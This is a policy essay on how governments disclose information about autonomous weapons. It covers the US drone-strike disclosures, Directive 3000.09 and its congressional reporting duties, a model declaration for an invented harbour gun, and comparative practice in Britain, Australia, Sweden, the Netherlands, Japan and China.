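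In July 2010 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel wrote a 41-page classified memorandum on a planned operation against Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen. A drone strike killed him in Yemen in September 2011. The ACLU and two *New York Times* reporters asked for the government's legal advice on such killings. Agencies at first refused even to confirm that many of the documents existed, while senior officials gave speeches assuring the public that the killings were lawful. In February 2013 the Justice Department released a 16-page White Paper containing nearly all of the memorandum's reasoning, days after the paper had leaked.

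In *The New York Times Company v. United States* (2014), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, held that the government had given up the secrecy of its legal analysis but not of any operational details. The judges therefore withheld the opening part of the memorandum on killing al-Awlaki, which covered intelligence about his group and how agencies would carry out the killing. They ordered the release, with some deletions, of the parts explaining why the killing would be lawful. They saw no point in hiding the country involved or the CIA's role, since officials had already made both plain.

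The ruling gives applicants limited help, because the government's own disclosures settled the case and the judges did not decide whether officials may classify legal analysis in general. A year later, in *The New York Times Co. v. US DOJ* (2015), the Second Circuit kept secret all but one of the other legal documents at issue. Under a similar rule, a navy that announced only that its gun "has passed a legal review" could probably keep the review secret, but one that published a detailed summary might have to release the reasoning behind it. That risk might lead a cautious ministry to publish less.

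Casualty figures were the most measurable part of the disclosure. On 1 July 2016 Obama ordered the Director of National Intelligence to publish a yearly unclassified summary of strikes and deaths outside "areas of active hostilities", which were then Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's first *Summary of Information Regarding U.S. Counterterrorism Strikes Outside Areas of Active Hostilities* (2016) covered nearly seven years. The office's next report, *Summary of 2016 Information Regarding United States Counterterrorism Strikes* (2017), covered a single year.

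| Period | Strikes | Combatant deaths | Non-combatant deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2009 to 31 December 2015 | 473 | 2,372–2,581 | 64–116 |
| 2016 | 53 | 431–441 | 1 |

Neither summary broke the totals down by country or date, or described a single strike. For the earlier period, non-governmental organisations estimated between 200 and slightly more than 900 non-combatant deaths. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence attributed the gap between these estimates and its own figures partly to intelligence the organisations lacked, and partly to misinformation that terrorist groups had planted in local media. Either explanation could be right. The summaries showed the scale of the programme, but outsiders could not test the explanations without knowing which deaths the government had counted and how it had classified them.

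There is little sign that these disclosures did harm. The government had warned in court that agencies would hesitate to ask for legal advice if it might become public, but the judges did not accept this. When the White House later ended the yearly casualty figures, officials called the requirement "superfluous" and a burden on intelligence agencies, which is a complaint about paperwork rather than a claim of harm (The Washington Times, 2019). However, evidence of harm could itself be secret, and totals that omit places and dates were unlikely to help anyone avoid a drone strike. The episode therefore supports publishing rules, responsibilities and totals, but it is weak evidence that a state could safely publish an account of every strike.

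The Trump administration ignored the May 2018 deadline for the yearly figures, according to TribLive's *Trump cancels report on civilian deaths in drone strikes* (2019). On 6 March 2019 the president used one sentence in the White House's *Executive Order 13862* (2019) to revoke the requirement to publish them, removing one section of Obama's order and leaving the rest in place.

Congress had by then passed its own law requiring the Pentagon to report civilian casualties each year. The White House's *Revocation of Reporting Requirement* notes that this report must be unclassified, though it may have a classified annex, and that the Pentagon must publish it unless the Secretary of Defense certifies a threat to national security. A president cannot repeal that duty by executive order. But Just Security pointed out that the law covered neither combatant deaths nor CIA strikes, both of which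 the revoked summary had included.

Officials could also reduce what the public learned without revoking anything. Siemion notes that the Trump administration at least temporarily designated parts of Yemen and Somalia as areas of active hostilities, where the 2013 rules did not apply. Since the casualty summary covered only strikes outside such areas, these designations would also have removed strikes from the count. A legislature that wanted lasting declarations about autonomous weapons would have to put both the duty to publish and the definitions into law.

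### A model declaration for the harbour system

With the tests and the drone precedent in mind, the invented navy might publish the following text. Its numbers are invented too.

> The navy operates an autonomous gun at this port to protect moored warships from uncrewed explosive boats. Once an officer has switched it on, the gun can select and fire on targets without anyone approving each shot, but an operator watches it throughout and can stop it. It fires only on boats that its software classifies as uncrewed, and only between the yellow buoys and the naval quay. The navy does not use it against crewed vessels, swimmers or aircraft. A red light on the harbour wall flashes whenever the gun is active. Anyone whose boat is drifting towards the buoys should call harbour control, which can have the gun stopped. The port commander authorises each activation, which ends after a fixed period,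 and answers for what the gun does. If the operator's link to the gun fails, the gun stops firing. The software mistook a crewed boat for an uncrewed one in 4 of 2,000 test passages by crewed boats. In nine out of ten separate trials of such mistakes, trained operators using the normal display stopped the gun before it fired. The navy tested the gun in all the conditions in which commanders may use it. It has published its legal review of the gun, without the passages on performance. Within 30 days of any firing, it will publish the date, what the gun hit, whether anyone was hurt and whether the operator intervened. The port office accepts claims for damage and injury. The navy withholds the positions and sensitivity of the sensors, the features by which the software recognises an uncrewed boat, and the speed and capacity of the gun, because an attacker could use these to evade or overwhelm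 it.

Telling drifting crews to call harbour control makes their safety depend on a person and reveals nothing about the sensors. If they were told to stand up and wave instead, and the software looks for upright figures, an attacker would learn where to put a dummy. An attacker could still fake a distress call, so the port would need a patrol boat ready to meet any vessel that made one.

The table sorts the main items. The declaration includes information marked "general terms" but leaves out the exact figures or details.

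| Information | Where it belongs | Reason | Disputed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target class | Public | People on the water need to know whether the gun could fire on them | No |
| Zone | Public | Boats have to avoid it, and the buoys already mark it | No |
| Hours | General terms | The light warns nearby boats, but a timetable would tell an attacker when to come | No |
| Who can stop it | Public, by post | The public can hold an office responsible without knowing operators' names or shift sizes | No |
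| Behaviour when the link fails | Public | Neighbours learn that the gun will not fire unsupervised, but attackers learn what cutting the link would do | Yes |
| Reaction time | General terms | Trial results show whether operators can intervene, while the number of seconds would help an attacker plan a run | Yes |
| Error rates | Public for crewed boats taken as uncrewed; secret for the reverse | The first error endangers bystanders, and the second lets attackers through | Yes |
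| Test conditions | General terms | A full list would reveal any gaps | Yes |
| Sensor thresholds | Secret | They show directly how to avoid detection | No |
| Location | Port public; positions of sensors and control room secret | The marked zone gives away the port, but exact positions would help an attacker disable the gun | No |
| Each firing | Public, without performance data | People need to learn of deaths and mistakes, but a full account could show how well the gun works | Yes |

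The two legal tests lead to different results for the failed link. An American official could classify the fact because the damage is easy to describe. Under the Tshwane Principles, the official would also have to consider whether the navy could reduce the harm at reasonable cost. The navy can protect the link at a fixed port, so the fact is public under the model. The same reasoning might favour secrecy for a drone that depends on a radio link.

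Critics could fairly object that the reaction-time result, "nine times out of ten", depends on how the navy ran the trials. An operator who knows that the next boat is a test will react faster than one in the sixth hour of a quiet night. The navy could partly answer this by stating that it held the trials without warning, during ordinary shifts.

A blanket rule does the most damage when it covers error rates. The software can mistake a crewed boat for an uncrewed one, or the reverse, and officials who treat these two errors as one will probably classify both rates. A fisherman needs to know the first rate to judge the danger. If 500 crewed boats stray into the active zone each year and the software misjudges 0.2 per cent of them, it will make about one such mistake a year. If operators stop nine in ten of these mistakes, the gun will fire on a crewed boat about once a decade.

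That estimate is rough, but it still gives the public something to debate. It is based on only four errors, so the true rate could be more than double. A boat that confuses the software, perhaps because its only occupant is lying down, may also confuse the operator.

The navy may object that the two error rates are related. Software that classifies a boat as uncrewed only on strong evidence will rarely endanger fishermen but will let more attackers through, so an attacker might infer a weakness from a very low published figure. This is a mosaic argument, and the navy should have to show what an attacker could work out. An attacker cannot derive one rate from the other without knowing how well the software tells the two kinds of boat apart.

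The sentence about test conditions is the least satisfying in the declaration. It would be true whether a navy tested the gun in every kind of weather or tested it only on calm days and allowed its use only on calm days. Only the full list of test conditions would show which, and that list belongs in the classified annex, where cleared legislators can compare it with the weather in which commanders have used the gun.

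Reports of individual firings disclose more than the United States did in its drone figures, which never described a single strike. They follow the Tshwane presumption that a state should disclose the circumstances of deaths it is responsible for. An enemy that sent the boat already knows when it set out and that it did not come back, so a navy has less reason to fear that each report would reveal something about the gun. If the boat belonged to a fisherman, his family may have no other way to learn what happened to him.

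## What does the United States disclose?

The United States publishes detailed rules for approving autonomous weapons but says almost nothing about which weapons it has approved. When the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012, no other country had made such a detailed policy public, according to Human Rights Watch. Anyone can look up which officials would have to approve a version of the harbour gun that roamed and hunted ships without an operator, but not whether those officials have ever approved anything like it.

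### How the approval procedure works

The Department of Defense's directive covers the design, purchase, testing and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It leaves out cyber weapons, mines and unarmed drones, among other things. Human Rights Watch says the directive does not bind the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones.

Every weapon under the directive must go through realistic tests and a legal review, and its design must let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". Certain autonomous weapons also need a senior review before formal development and another before fielding, and three top officials must all approve the weapon each time. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research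 and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, who oversees purchasing, in the second.

In the largest programmes, formal development begins at Milestone B, a fixed stage in Pentagon procurement. In others it begins after a preliminary design review. Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use. It includes prototypes that troops will use in operations but excludes tests, exercises and experiments. So a military service can work out the basic design of an autonomous weapon before any of these officials has to approve it, and can use it in exercises before they approve it for operations.

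| What the reviewers check | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise it | Demonstrations have shown that the controls, training and tactics allow it |
| Limits of time and area | The weapon is designed to stay within them, or else to stop or ask the operator | No separate item |
| Risk to people and things that are not targets | The design and the plan for using the weapon take account of it | No separate item |
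| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy interference | Tests have assessed performance and shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| Failures | The design makes them less likely and less harmful | Safeguards are in place, along with monitoring for changes that could cause failures |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

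The officials judge mainly plans at the first point and results at the second. The Pentagon could announce that a particular weapon had satisfied almost any of these items without helping an enemy. For example, the statement "Demonstrations have shown that trained operators can deactivate it" reveals much less than the test data would.

A military service that wants approval for an autonomous weapon applies to the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office. A working group supports the reviewers and, when asked, advises services on whether a weapon needs review. Its members come from the policy, purchasing, research, legal, AI and testing offices and the Joint Staff. They are all federal employees or members of the military, so nobody outside the government sees the review file.

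The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". Any of the four reviewing officials may request a waiver. The directive does not define urgency or limit how long a waiver can last. The waiver clause covers only the senior review, and the general duties to test a weapon and review its legality appear elsewhere in the directive.

The harbour gun would not need the senior review, because the directive exempts supervised weapons used for this kind of static defence. Officials are supposed to record that an exemption applies, but the record stays inside the Pentagon.

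The directive does not require the Pentagon to announce approvals, refusals or waivers. The assistant to the secretary for public affairs coordinates guidance on handling public questions about these weapons, but the directive does not specify what that guidance should contain. The "transparent" technology it calls for need only be transparent to the relevant personnel. The Pentagon cleared the directive itself for public release.

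### What officials have said about using the procedure

In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review. That answer covered more than six years and every weapon the department had, and it is hard to see how an enemy could have used it. But it left the reason unclear. The Pentagon might have had no plans for weapons that needed the review, or it might have treated all its autonomous weapons as exempt.

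After the Pentagon reissued the directive in January 2023, officials stopped giving answers of this kind. Human Rights Watch attended a briefing for civil society groups on 30 January, five days after the new version took effect. When asked whether any weapon had been reviewed under the 2012 directive, an official said he could not comment on individual weapons.

DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* describes its reporter's repeated attempts to learn about the reviews. In the summer, Michael Horowitz, who directed the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, mentioned "lots of conversations" about different systems but would not discuss any of them. In August, another official said the process had started but was unsure how much more to say, because "it's not unclassified". In September, a spokesperson wrote that the department could not comment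 on the review "with regard to any particular weapon system". The reporter then asked whether any weapon had been through the review and whether refusing to comment was official policy. The spokesperson repeated the earlier answer and gave no explicit reason for it.

The Pentagon has a reasonable case for refusing to discuss a particular weapon. If it confirmed that a certain drone had passed the senior review as an autonomous weapon, an enemy would learn that jamming the operator's link might not stop it. But in 2019 the Pentagon did answer the broader question of whether any weapon had been through the review.

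One argument for refusing to answer even that question is that if officials say "none" every year and then decline to comment, everyone can guess what has changed. To hide the first review, they would have had to refuse from the beginning. But they had already answered in 2019, so the refusals in 2023 suggested that reviews had begun, as did the official's remark in August. Neither the refusals nor the remark showed that anyone had approved a weapon.

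The Pentagon could publish yearly totals of approvals, refusals and waivers without naming weapons. If a total were only one, analysts who follow defence contracts might still guess which weapon it was. Larger totals would reveal less about each weapon while showing more of how the procedure works, such as whether reviewers ever refuse approval.

The Pentagon talks publicly about older autonomous systems. In 2023, Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks described decades of experience with autonomy, from Aegis destroyers to the Phalanx guns that defend ships and bases. The public already knows roughly what these defensive systems are for. The Pentagon discloses much less about newer weapons and the decisions officials have made on them. In June 2026, DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* still described the department as "largely unforthcoming" about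 how it applied the directive.

Because the rule is public, outsiders can at least check what officials claim about it. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official said in June 2026 that the department maintains in the directive that "a human operator has always been in the loop" when it uses autonomous capabilities. The directive contains no such requirement, and it allows autonomous weapons that meet its conditions. Two months earlier, the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) pointed out that the rule on human judgement does not mean that a human is in the loop.

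The official's statement is too vague to show what "in the loop" meant. The official may have used the phrase loosely, to mean that a person always decides to deploy the weapon. If the official meant that American forces had only ever used weapons whose targets an operator selects, that would be an important disclosure about practice, but it would be hard to reconcile with the Phalanx, which can fire on incoming missiles without an operator choosing each one.

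### What Congress has required

Congress has used the annual defence acts to find out more. According to the Congressional Research Service, the 2024 act requires the secretary of defense to notify the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers within 30 days of any change to the directive, describing the change and explaining the reasons for it.

Section 1066 of the 2025 act, *Reports on approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapon systems*, goes further. It requires the secretary to send the committees a report every year containing four lists:

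- weapons that senior officials have approved under the directive, with the dates
- weapons that have received a waiver, with the dates
- weapons still under review
- weapons that officials reviewed and did not approve

The first report was due by 31 December 2025 and had to cover all earlier periods that the secretary considered relevant. Each later report covers only the time since the previous one. The duty ends on 31 December 2029, so the committees should receive five reports. Each report must be unclassified but may have a classified annex.

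The rejected weapons may be the most useful part of the report for judging the review procedure, since they would show that senior officials sometimes block a weapon. They should also be among the easier entries to publish because American forces will not use those weapons, although a rival might still learn what the Pentagon had tried to build. The provision's title includes the word "deployment", but the law does not require the report to say how many of each weapon the military has, where it keeps them, what they have done, or why officials approved or rejected them.

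Section 1061 of the 2026 act, *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, covers weapons for which the senior review is waived. The secretary must notify the same committees within 30 days of a waiver, giving the reason, a description of the weapon or technology, and how long the waiver should last. These notices too must be unclassified, with a classified annex if the secretary thinks it necessary. The section sets no end date for the notification requirement.

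The same section also now requires the yearly lists to include weapons for which officials waived a legal review, weapons whose review is unfinished, and weapons that failed one. The committees will see that a legal problem stopped a weapon, but the law does not entitle them to the lawyers' reasoning.

A hypothetical case shows how the two laws work together. Suppose the American navy builds the roaming gun, and the deputy secretary grants it a one-year waiver on 1 March 2027. The committees must be told of the waiver by 31 March, including the reason for it and when it is expected to end. The report due that December must list the gun and the waiver's date. In March 2028 the deputy secretary extends the waiver by two years. Section 1061 does not expressly require another notice for an extension, and the next yearly report covers only what has happened since the last one, so the committees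 might reasonably believe that the waiver had ended.

In *The NDAA*, a commentary on the defence acts, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) identify this gap and suggest that Congress require an update whenever a waiver outlasts its expected duration, and regular updates on any waiver without an end date. Without such a rule, a measure meant for emergencies could become a routine way to avoid the review.

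### Unclassified reports that nobody has to publish

Shortly before Congress passed the 2025 act, DefenseScoop called the requirement for an unclassified report notable "for public transparency". An unclassified report does help transparency, because members can discuss its list in public and their staff can read it without a clearance. But "unclassified" means only that officials have not formally made the document secret, and a committee may release it or leave it unpublished.

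Congress required the Pentagon to publish its yearly report on civilian casualties, but Sections 1066 and 1061 contain no equivalent clause. They also give no guidance on what belongs in the annex, so the Pentagon could submit an unclassified page that refers the reader to the annex for every list. Members of Congress who objected could not reveal what the annex contained.

It is unclear whether the committees received the first report on time, or at all, and no copy appears to be public. The Congressional Research Service described the reporting duty in March and April 2026, and Basumallik and colleagues discussed it in July, but neither mentioned the Pentagon delivering a report.

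Almost a year after the due date, a citizen cannot tell whether the reporting law is working. The Pentagon may have met the deadline, since committees receive many reports that they never announce, and a report with every name in its annex would leave little public evidence. A public note confirming that the report had arrived and giving the number of weapons in each list would let citizens check without identifying any of the weapons.

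Both laws also depend on the directive's categories. They remain in force if the Pentagon replaces the directive, because Congress included any "successor" document. But the approval list covers only weapons approved under the directive, so a new version that exempted more weapons from senior review would shorten the list without breaking the law. The harbour gun is already exempt, so even if it had sunk a fishing boat, it would normally appear in none of the yearly lists.

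Section 1066 covers "lethal autonomous weapons" but does not define them, which adds uncertainty about what must be reported. The directive's category also includes non-lethal weapons. The Congressional Research Service uses the phrase for weapons with a human "out of the loop", which would exclude supervised weapons. If the Pentagon adopted this narrower reading, it could submit a much shorter report. The public would not know which reading it had chosen unless the report included the definition.

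### What the 2026 bills would change

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee added rules for autonomous weapons to its draft of the 2027 defence act. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the text largely follows the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The committee's Republican majority accepted the rules, and the draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

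The draft would write the directive's review into law, so a secretary could no longer abolish it by issuing a new policy. It would require that people be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and that the weapon record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. It would also set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. According to NOTUS, the Pentagon would also have to report incidents to Congress and share details of its safety tests.

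These rules would produce much better evidence about autonomous weapons, which honest disclosure requires. For example, an investigator could compare the harbour gun's record of a firing with what the operator remembered. But the reports would still go to Congress rather than the public. The rules would also depend heavily on the Pentagon's operational testing office, which would have to make sure the weapons work as expected in realistic conditions. The Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

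Basumallik and colleagues found that the Senate draft does not directly address waivers, so it is unclear whether the deputy secretary could still grant them. The House committee's draft is less detailed. It would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy, including procedures to identify the commanders or operators responsible for authorising, supervising and ending the use of force. A declaration needs similar information about human oversight, but the Pentagon could follow these procedures without telling outsiders which post-holder was responsible for a given weapon.

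Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act, a separate bill from 8 June, would require the Pentagon to keep its ethical principles for AI and its strategy for responsible AI available to the public. The Pentagon would have to publish any revision to either document at least 30 days before the change took effect, which would give outsiders time to object. But both documents are general policy, and the requirement does not cover Directive 3000.09.

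The bill would send everything more specific to six congressional committees, those on intelligence, armed services and the judiciary in each chamber. Twice a year they would receive accounts of significant uses of military AI, with an assessment of how well human oversight had worked and details of incidents that killed or injured civilians. The Pentagon would have to review every covered weapon already in use and attest whether it complied with the act. It would also have to tell the committees which weapons in service did not comply and why it was still using them. The bill does not require anyone to publish these reports, even in summary, so a family that had lost someone to the harbour gun could not read the incident report that would be useful to them.

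If the HALO Act became law, its text would nevertheless disclose how American armed drones are supposed to behave when they lose contact with their operators. An uncrewed weapon in that situation would not be allowed to select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. Schiff's bill includes this rule as a safeguard, although anyone could read it, including an enemy with a jammer. A navy that considered the same fact about its harbour gun too dangerous to publish would have to explain why its case is different.

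House and Senate negotiators have since produced a common text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, dated 8 December 2026. Its parts on procurement and research keep several measures on autonomy, including standards for autonomous weapons that shoot down small drones, autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels, and a plan and report on autonomous capabilities for reconnaissance and security units. One section covers the availability of the operational testing office's annual reports, which could help outsiders if it means the reports will be public.

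No section heading in the procurement and research parts mentions the senior review or Directive 3000.09. The negotiators may still have kept the Senate's rules, since Congress placed sections 1066 and 1061 in a later part of their acts. But the measures in these two parts cannot be taken as a substitute for the Senate's framework. Congress can require engineers to give an uncrewed vessel a certain degree of autonomy without the public learning who can stop the vessel.

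### A new directive and a new command

The White House's June 2026 memorandum on military AI set a deadline of 3 September for the next version of Directive 3000.09. No new version appears to be public as of early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued a revision without publishing it. The defence committees should know which, because the 2024 act entitles them to notice of any change. The public can read the 2023 directive but cannot be sure it is still in force.

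The memorandum also orders a review of the directive every year. Until now the text has changed slowly. Human Rights Watch notes that the Pentagon reissued it in 2017 without substantive change and revised it in 2023. Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that a policy on this technology can be out of date within six months, which is a good reason to revise it more often. But frequent revision would also make old announcements harder to interpret. If a navy declared in 2029 that its gun had passed the senior review, readers would need the approval date to know which version of the rules applied. Section 1066 requires those dates only in the reports to committees.

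A classified annex to the memorandum could matter more. The White House ordered one within 90 days "to address sensitive national security issues", but did not say publicly whether it would cover autonomous weapons or other subjects, such as intelligence systems or computer security. If it does cover autonomous weapons, the published directive may no longer contain the whole rule. The public might read that three officials must approve a weapon and never learn of a secret exception. That would weaken the one kind of disclosure where the United States has been strong.

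The memorandum leaves room for more openness about testing. It tells the National Security Agency and other officials to draw up standard methods for testing national security AI, for publication "where appropriate". A published method would help readers judge what the navy meant by "tested" without revealing how the harbour gun had performed.

A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego sent the defence secretary six questions about the planned revision. Gallego (2026) asked what safeguards protected civilians in countries that host American forces, and whether anyone had assessed the risk that adversaries would provoke incidents to damage alliances. He also asked whether, and how often, allies had received briefings on autonomous weapons in or passing through their territory. A declaration could answer these questions in general terms. Gallego published the letter and asked for answers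 by 26 June, but his letter cannot compel the Pentagon to answer in public.

The Pentagon is planning an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under a single four-star headquarters. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the plan on 30 September 2026. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes an internal memo of 30 November that aims for the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027. The memo also sets a date for choosing a commander and describes the mission as delivering "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". The milestones Vincent reports, which are public because she obtained the memo, do not include any rules on public disclosure.

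The present directive would cover the new command, because it applies throughout the department. It forbids commanders to use non-exempt weapons without approval. But the military services, the defence agencies and the head of special operations are responsible for submitting weapons to the senior review. Hegseth wants the new command to have "service-like authorities". If these include buying its own weapons, the next version of the directive should state who in the command must submit them for review. Otherwise, if an approval were missing, an outsider could not tell whether the command or the service that supplied the drone was at fault.

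A single command might make it easier for the public to know where to send questions. Someone asking about an autonomous boat may now have to try the navy, the research office and the policy office in turn. A commander responsible for the whole field could publish one account of the types in use and the oversight they receive, and senators could ask the nominee for it at the confirmation hearing. But the Pentagon could just as easily use the command to refuse every request.

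Creating the command requires legislation, so Congress could make a yearly public report a condition of the command's new powers. The Pentagon plans to discuss those powers with Congress by 31 December 2026. But the memo also states that if Congress does not legislate, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Hegseth could then give the new organisation much of its work under existing powers, with no new duty to report on it.

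## What do other governments disclose?

Other governments also publish rules about military AI more readily than facts about the weapons those rules cover. In 2024 Australia, Britain, China, Israel, Japan, the Netherlands, Russia and Sweden sent the Secretary-General their views on autonomous weapons for the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). He had asked only for views, so none had to name a weapon. The Dutch defence ministry is unusual in publishing legal opinions on individual weapons.

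### The United Kingdom

Britain's main rules are in the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936. They apply to almost all AI in defence, from target recognition to personnel software. Under the American directive, whether a weapon goes to senior officials for review depends on what the weapon does, whereas under JSP 936 it depends on a rating of the ethical risk that remains when the planned safeguards are working.

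| Remaining ethical risk | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical | The ministry's second permanent secretary, a top civil servant, or exceptionally a minister |
| Severe or major | A body that oversees the whole of defence, such as the investment committee |
| Moderate or minor | The service or agency concerned, which may delegate the decision |

If the British navy owned the harbour gun and believed that operators would stop nearly every mistaken shot, it might rate the remaining risk as moderate and approve the gun itself. Under the ministry's rules, AI that applies physical force gets "special attention", but it goes to the central AI policy unit only if the risk is high enough. Knowing what the gun did would be enough to work out whether it needed the American senior review, but nobody outside the ministry could work out its British risk rating.

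The safeguards in JSP 936 are fairly specific. Project teams must set performance targets for the conditions in which a system will operate and have measures limiting its behaviour, for example by area, time or function. If a system in service behaves outside acceptable bounds, the ministry must withdraw it until someone at the right level has reviewed it.

For each agreed context of use, teams must explain where people are involved and who is ultimately responsible. For the harbour gun, that explanation would supply much of what a declaration needs. The ministry does not have to publish it, although JSP 936 calls for "as much transparency as possible within the security constraints" of defence.

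The ministry also states that JSP 936 does not list systems that comply with the policy, because compliance depends on how a system does something rather than on what it does. That is a good reason not to publish a list of acceptable ideas for weapons, but it applies poorly to approved weapons, because each approval concerns an actual system whose details officials have examined.

The public version replaces references to internal policies with a standard phrase. *Supporting Resources*, a guide produced with the ministry's research laboratory, says that a second part, the toolkit for assessing ethical risk, is not available to the general public, but that this may change. Without the toolkit, a reader cannot tell what separates a moderate risk from a major one.

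In the UK, seventeen defence organisations have each appointed a senior officer for responsible AI, who reports every year on how well the organisation follows the rules. The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) summarises these reports for the public. It describes the work as being at "a formative stage" and reports that over half of the organisations have introduced ethics guidance and training. The ministry does not identify the organisations that have no training, so readers cannot tell whether they include the Army or only bodies such as the Oil and Pipeline Agency. It could name them without revealing anything about a weapon.

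In December 2023, a House of Lords committee pressed the UK government for more in its report *Proceed with Caution*. The committee judged that the government had not lived up to its promise to be "ambitious, safe, responsible", according to *Aspiration vs reality*, UK Parliament's summary of the inquiry. The government replied in the Ministry of Defence's *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024).

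The sharpest disagreement was over whether the government should define "fully" and "partially" autonomous weapons, as the committee wanted. Ministers refused because campaigners might use an official definition as the starting point for a treaty banning such weapons. They also feared that a definition based on what a system could do would cover weapons whose autonomy commanders never used.

The government's refusal therefore protected its negotiating position rather than operational detail. Parallel Parliament reproduces an older ministerial answer that Britain "does not possess fully autonomous weapon systems" and did not intend to develop them, but nobody could test that assurance without a definition. The harbour gun might count as fully autonomous because nobody approves its shots, or it might not, because an operator can stop it. States in Geneva have now agreed a characterisation,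 which ministers could use.

The British government prefers to promise "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement". It explained that a defensive system at sea might warrant more autonomy than a weapon in a crowded city. Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty provision on legal reviews, objected in *New UK government position on autonomous weapons* that the phrase "could mean almost anything". JSP 936 partly addresses this by requiring teams to specify the human involvement for each use, but only inside the Ministry of Defence.

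The Lords committee also warned the government not to use secrecy to avoid accountability. The Ministry of Defence promised to share "suitable information" about classified programmes with Parliament through appropriate channels. This commits ministers to much less than the American reporting law, which specifies four lists and a yearly deadline. The ministry was more convincing when it declined to publish its annual spending on AI, comparing the task to pricing the AI inside a smartphone.

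The committee did get the Ministry of Defence to agree to publish the membership, terms of reference and minutes of its AI ethics panel. *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes* (2024) show that staff had JSP 936 by May 2024, while officials were still working to publish its first part. The public version is dated November, so the public waited about six months for rules that officials released with few visible changes.

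In *Defence*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Pollard (2025) said that JSP 936 applies to AI the ministry buys as well as AI it builds. That matters because Overton (2026) lists reliance on private contractors among his concerns in *Britain's military AI revolution*, along with secrecy and weak safeguards. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) calls for firmer limits as a new government pushes ahead with military AI.

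In *Autonomous military targeting*, Overton (2026) also criticises the ministry for failing to record civilian harm. A ministry without such records could not report how many fishermen the harbour gun had hurt, even if it published excellent rules for using it.

### Australia, Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan

Australia has explained its procedures in two papers for the Geneva talks. The first, from 2018, describes how its defence department reviews the legality of new weapons. The second, from 2019, describes a "system of control" that runs from a weapon's design, through testing and training, to an evaluation after its use. Australia argues that people control a weapon through all these steps together, even if nobody approves each shot.

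The system of control shows where each safeguard for the harbour gun would belong, but not whether the navy had applied it. Human Rights Watch's *Stopping Killer Robots* (2020) reported that Australia was developing and testing various autonomous weapons. An Australian who read both papers would not learn which of those weapons had passed a review.

Sweden has had a standing body for legal reviews of weapons since 1974. Its members have included lawyers, doctors, officers and weapons engineers. A government ordinance requires defence agencies to notify the body of new weapon projects. The public can read the ordinance, but the body does not routinely publish its findings.

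The Netherlands also has a standing commission, and its published opinions disclose more than any other government described here regularly discloses. When officials remove a passage, readers can at least see that something is missing. An opinion on the harbour gun could set out the legal rules and reasoning, with the sensor figures visibly redacted.

But readers of a Dutch opinion would still need to check what the government meant by "autonomous". In 2017 the Netherlands took a working definition to Geneva that covered weapons that select and attack targets matching set criteria, if people cannot stop the attack once it has begun. The harbour gun has a stop button, so that definition would not have covered it.

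Japan's defence ministry issued guidelines in June 2025 for researching and developing defence equipment that uses AI. Officials first sort projects by risk. High-risk projects then go through a legal and policy check, followed by a technical one. The legal and policy check is meant to stop any project for a fully autonomous lethal weapon in which people have no meaningful involvement.

Before anyone has spent much money on a weapon, the public and Japanese companies can learn from the guidelines what would disqualify it. But guidelines cannot show whether officials have ever rejected a project. A yearly count of projects that passed and failed each check would show this.

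### China, Russia and Israel

China has published a definition, but a very narrow one. In a 2018 paper it gave five characteristics of the weapons it was concerned about:

- they are lethal
- no human intervenes or has control at any point in the task
- nobody can stop them once they have started
- they kill indiscriminately, whatever the conditions or targets
- they can learn and expand their abilities beyond what people expect

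In 2022 China called weapons of this sort "unacceptable". It described others as acceptable, even if highly autonomous, provided they remain under human control, can be suspended by people at any time, and comply with the laws of war.

Few militaries would want a weapon with all five characteristics, since it would be as dangerous to its owner as to the enemy. The harbour gun falls outside the group because it has a stop button. A version that roamed the sea and hunted ships would also fall outside if it had a remote off switch, even if nobody was watching it. So a neighbour would learn almost nothing about the weapons China might build from a Chinese promise not to use unacceptable ones. According to Human Rights Watch, China also limited its April 2018 call for a ban by clarifying that it meant a ban on use, not on development or production.

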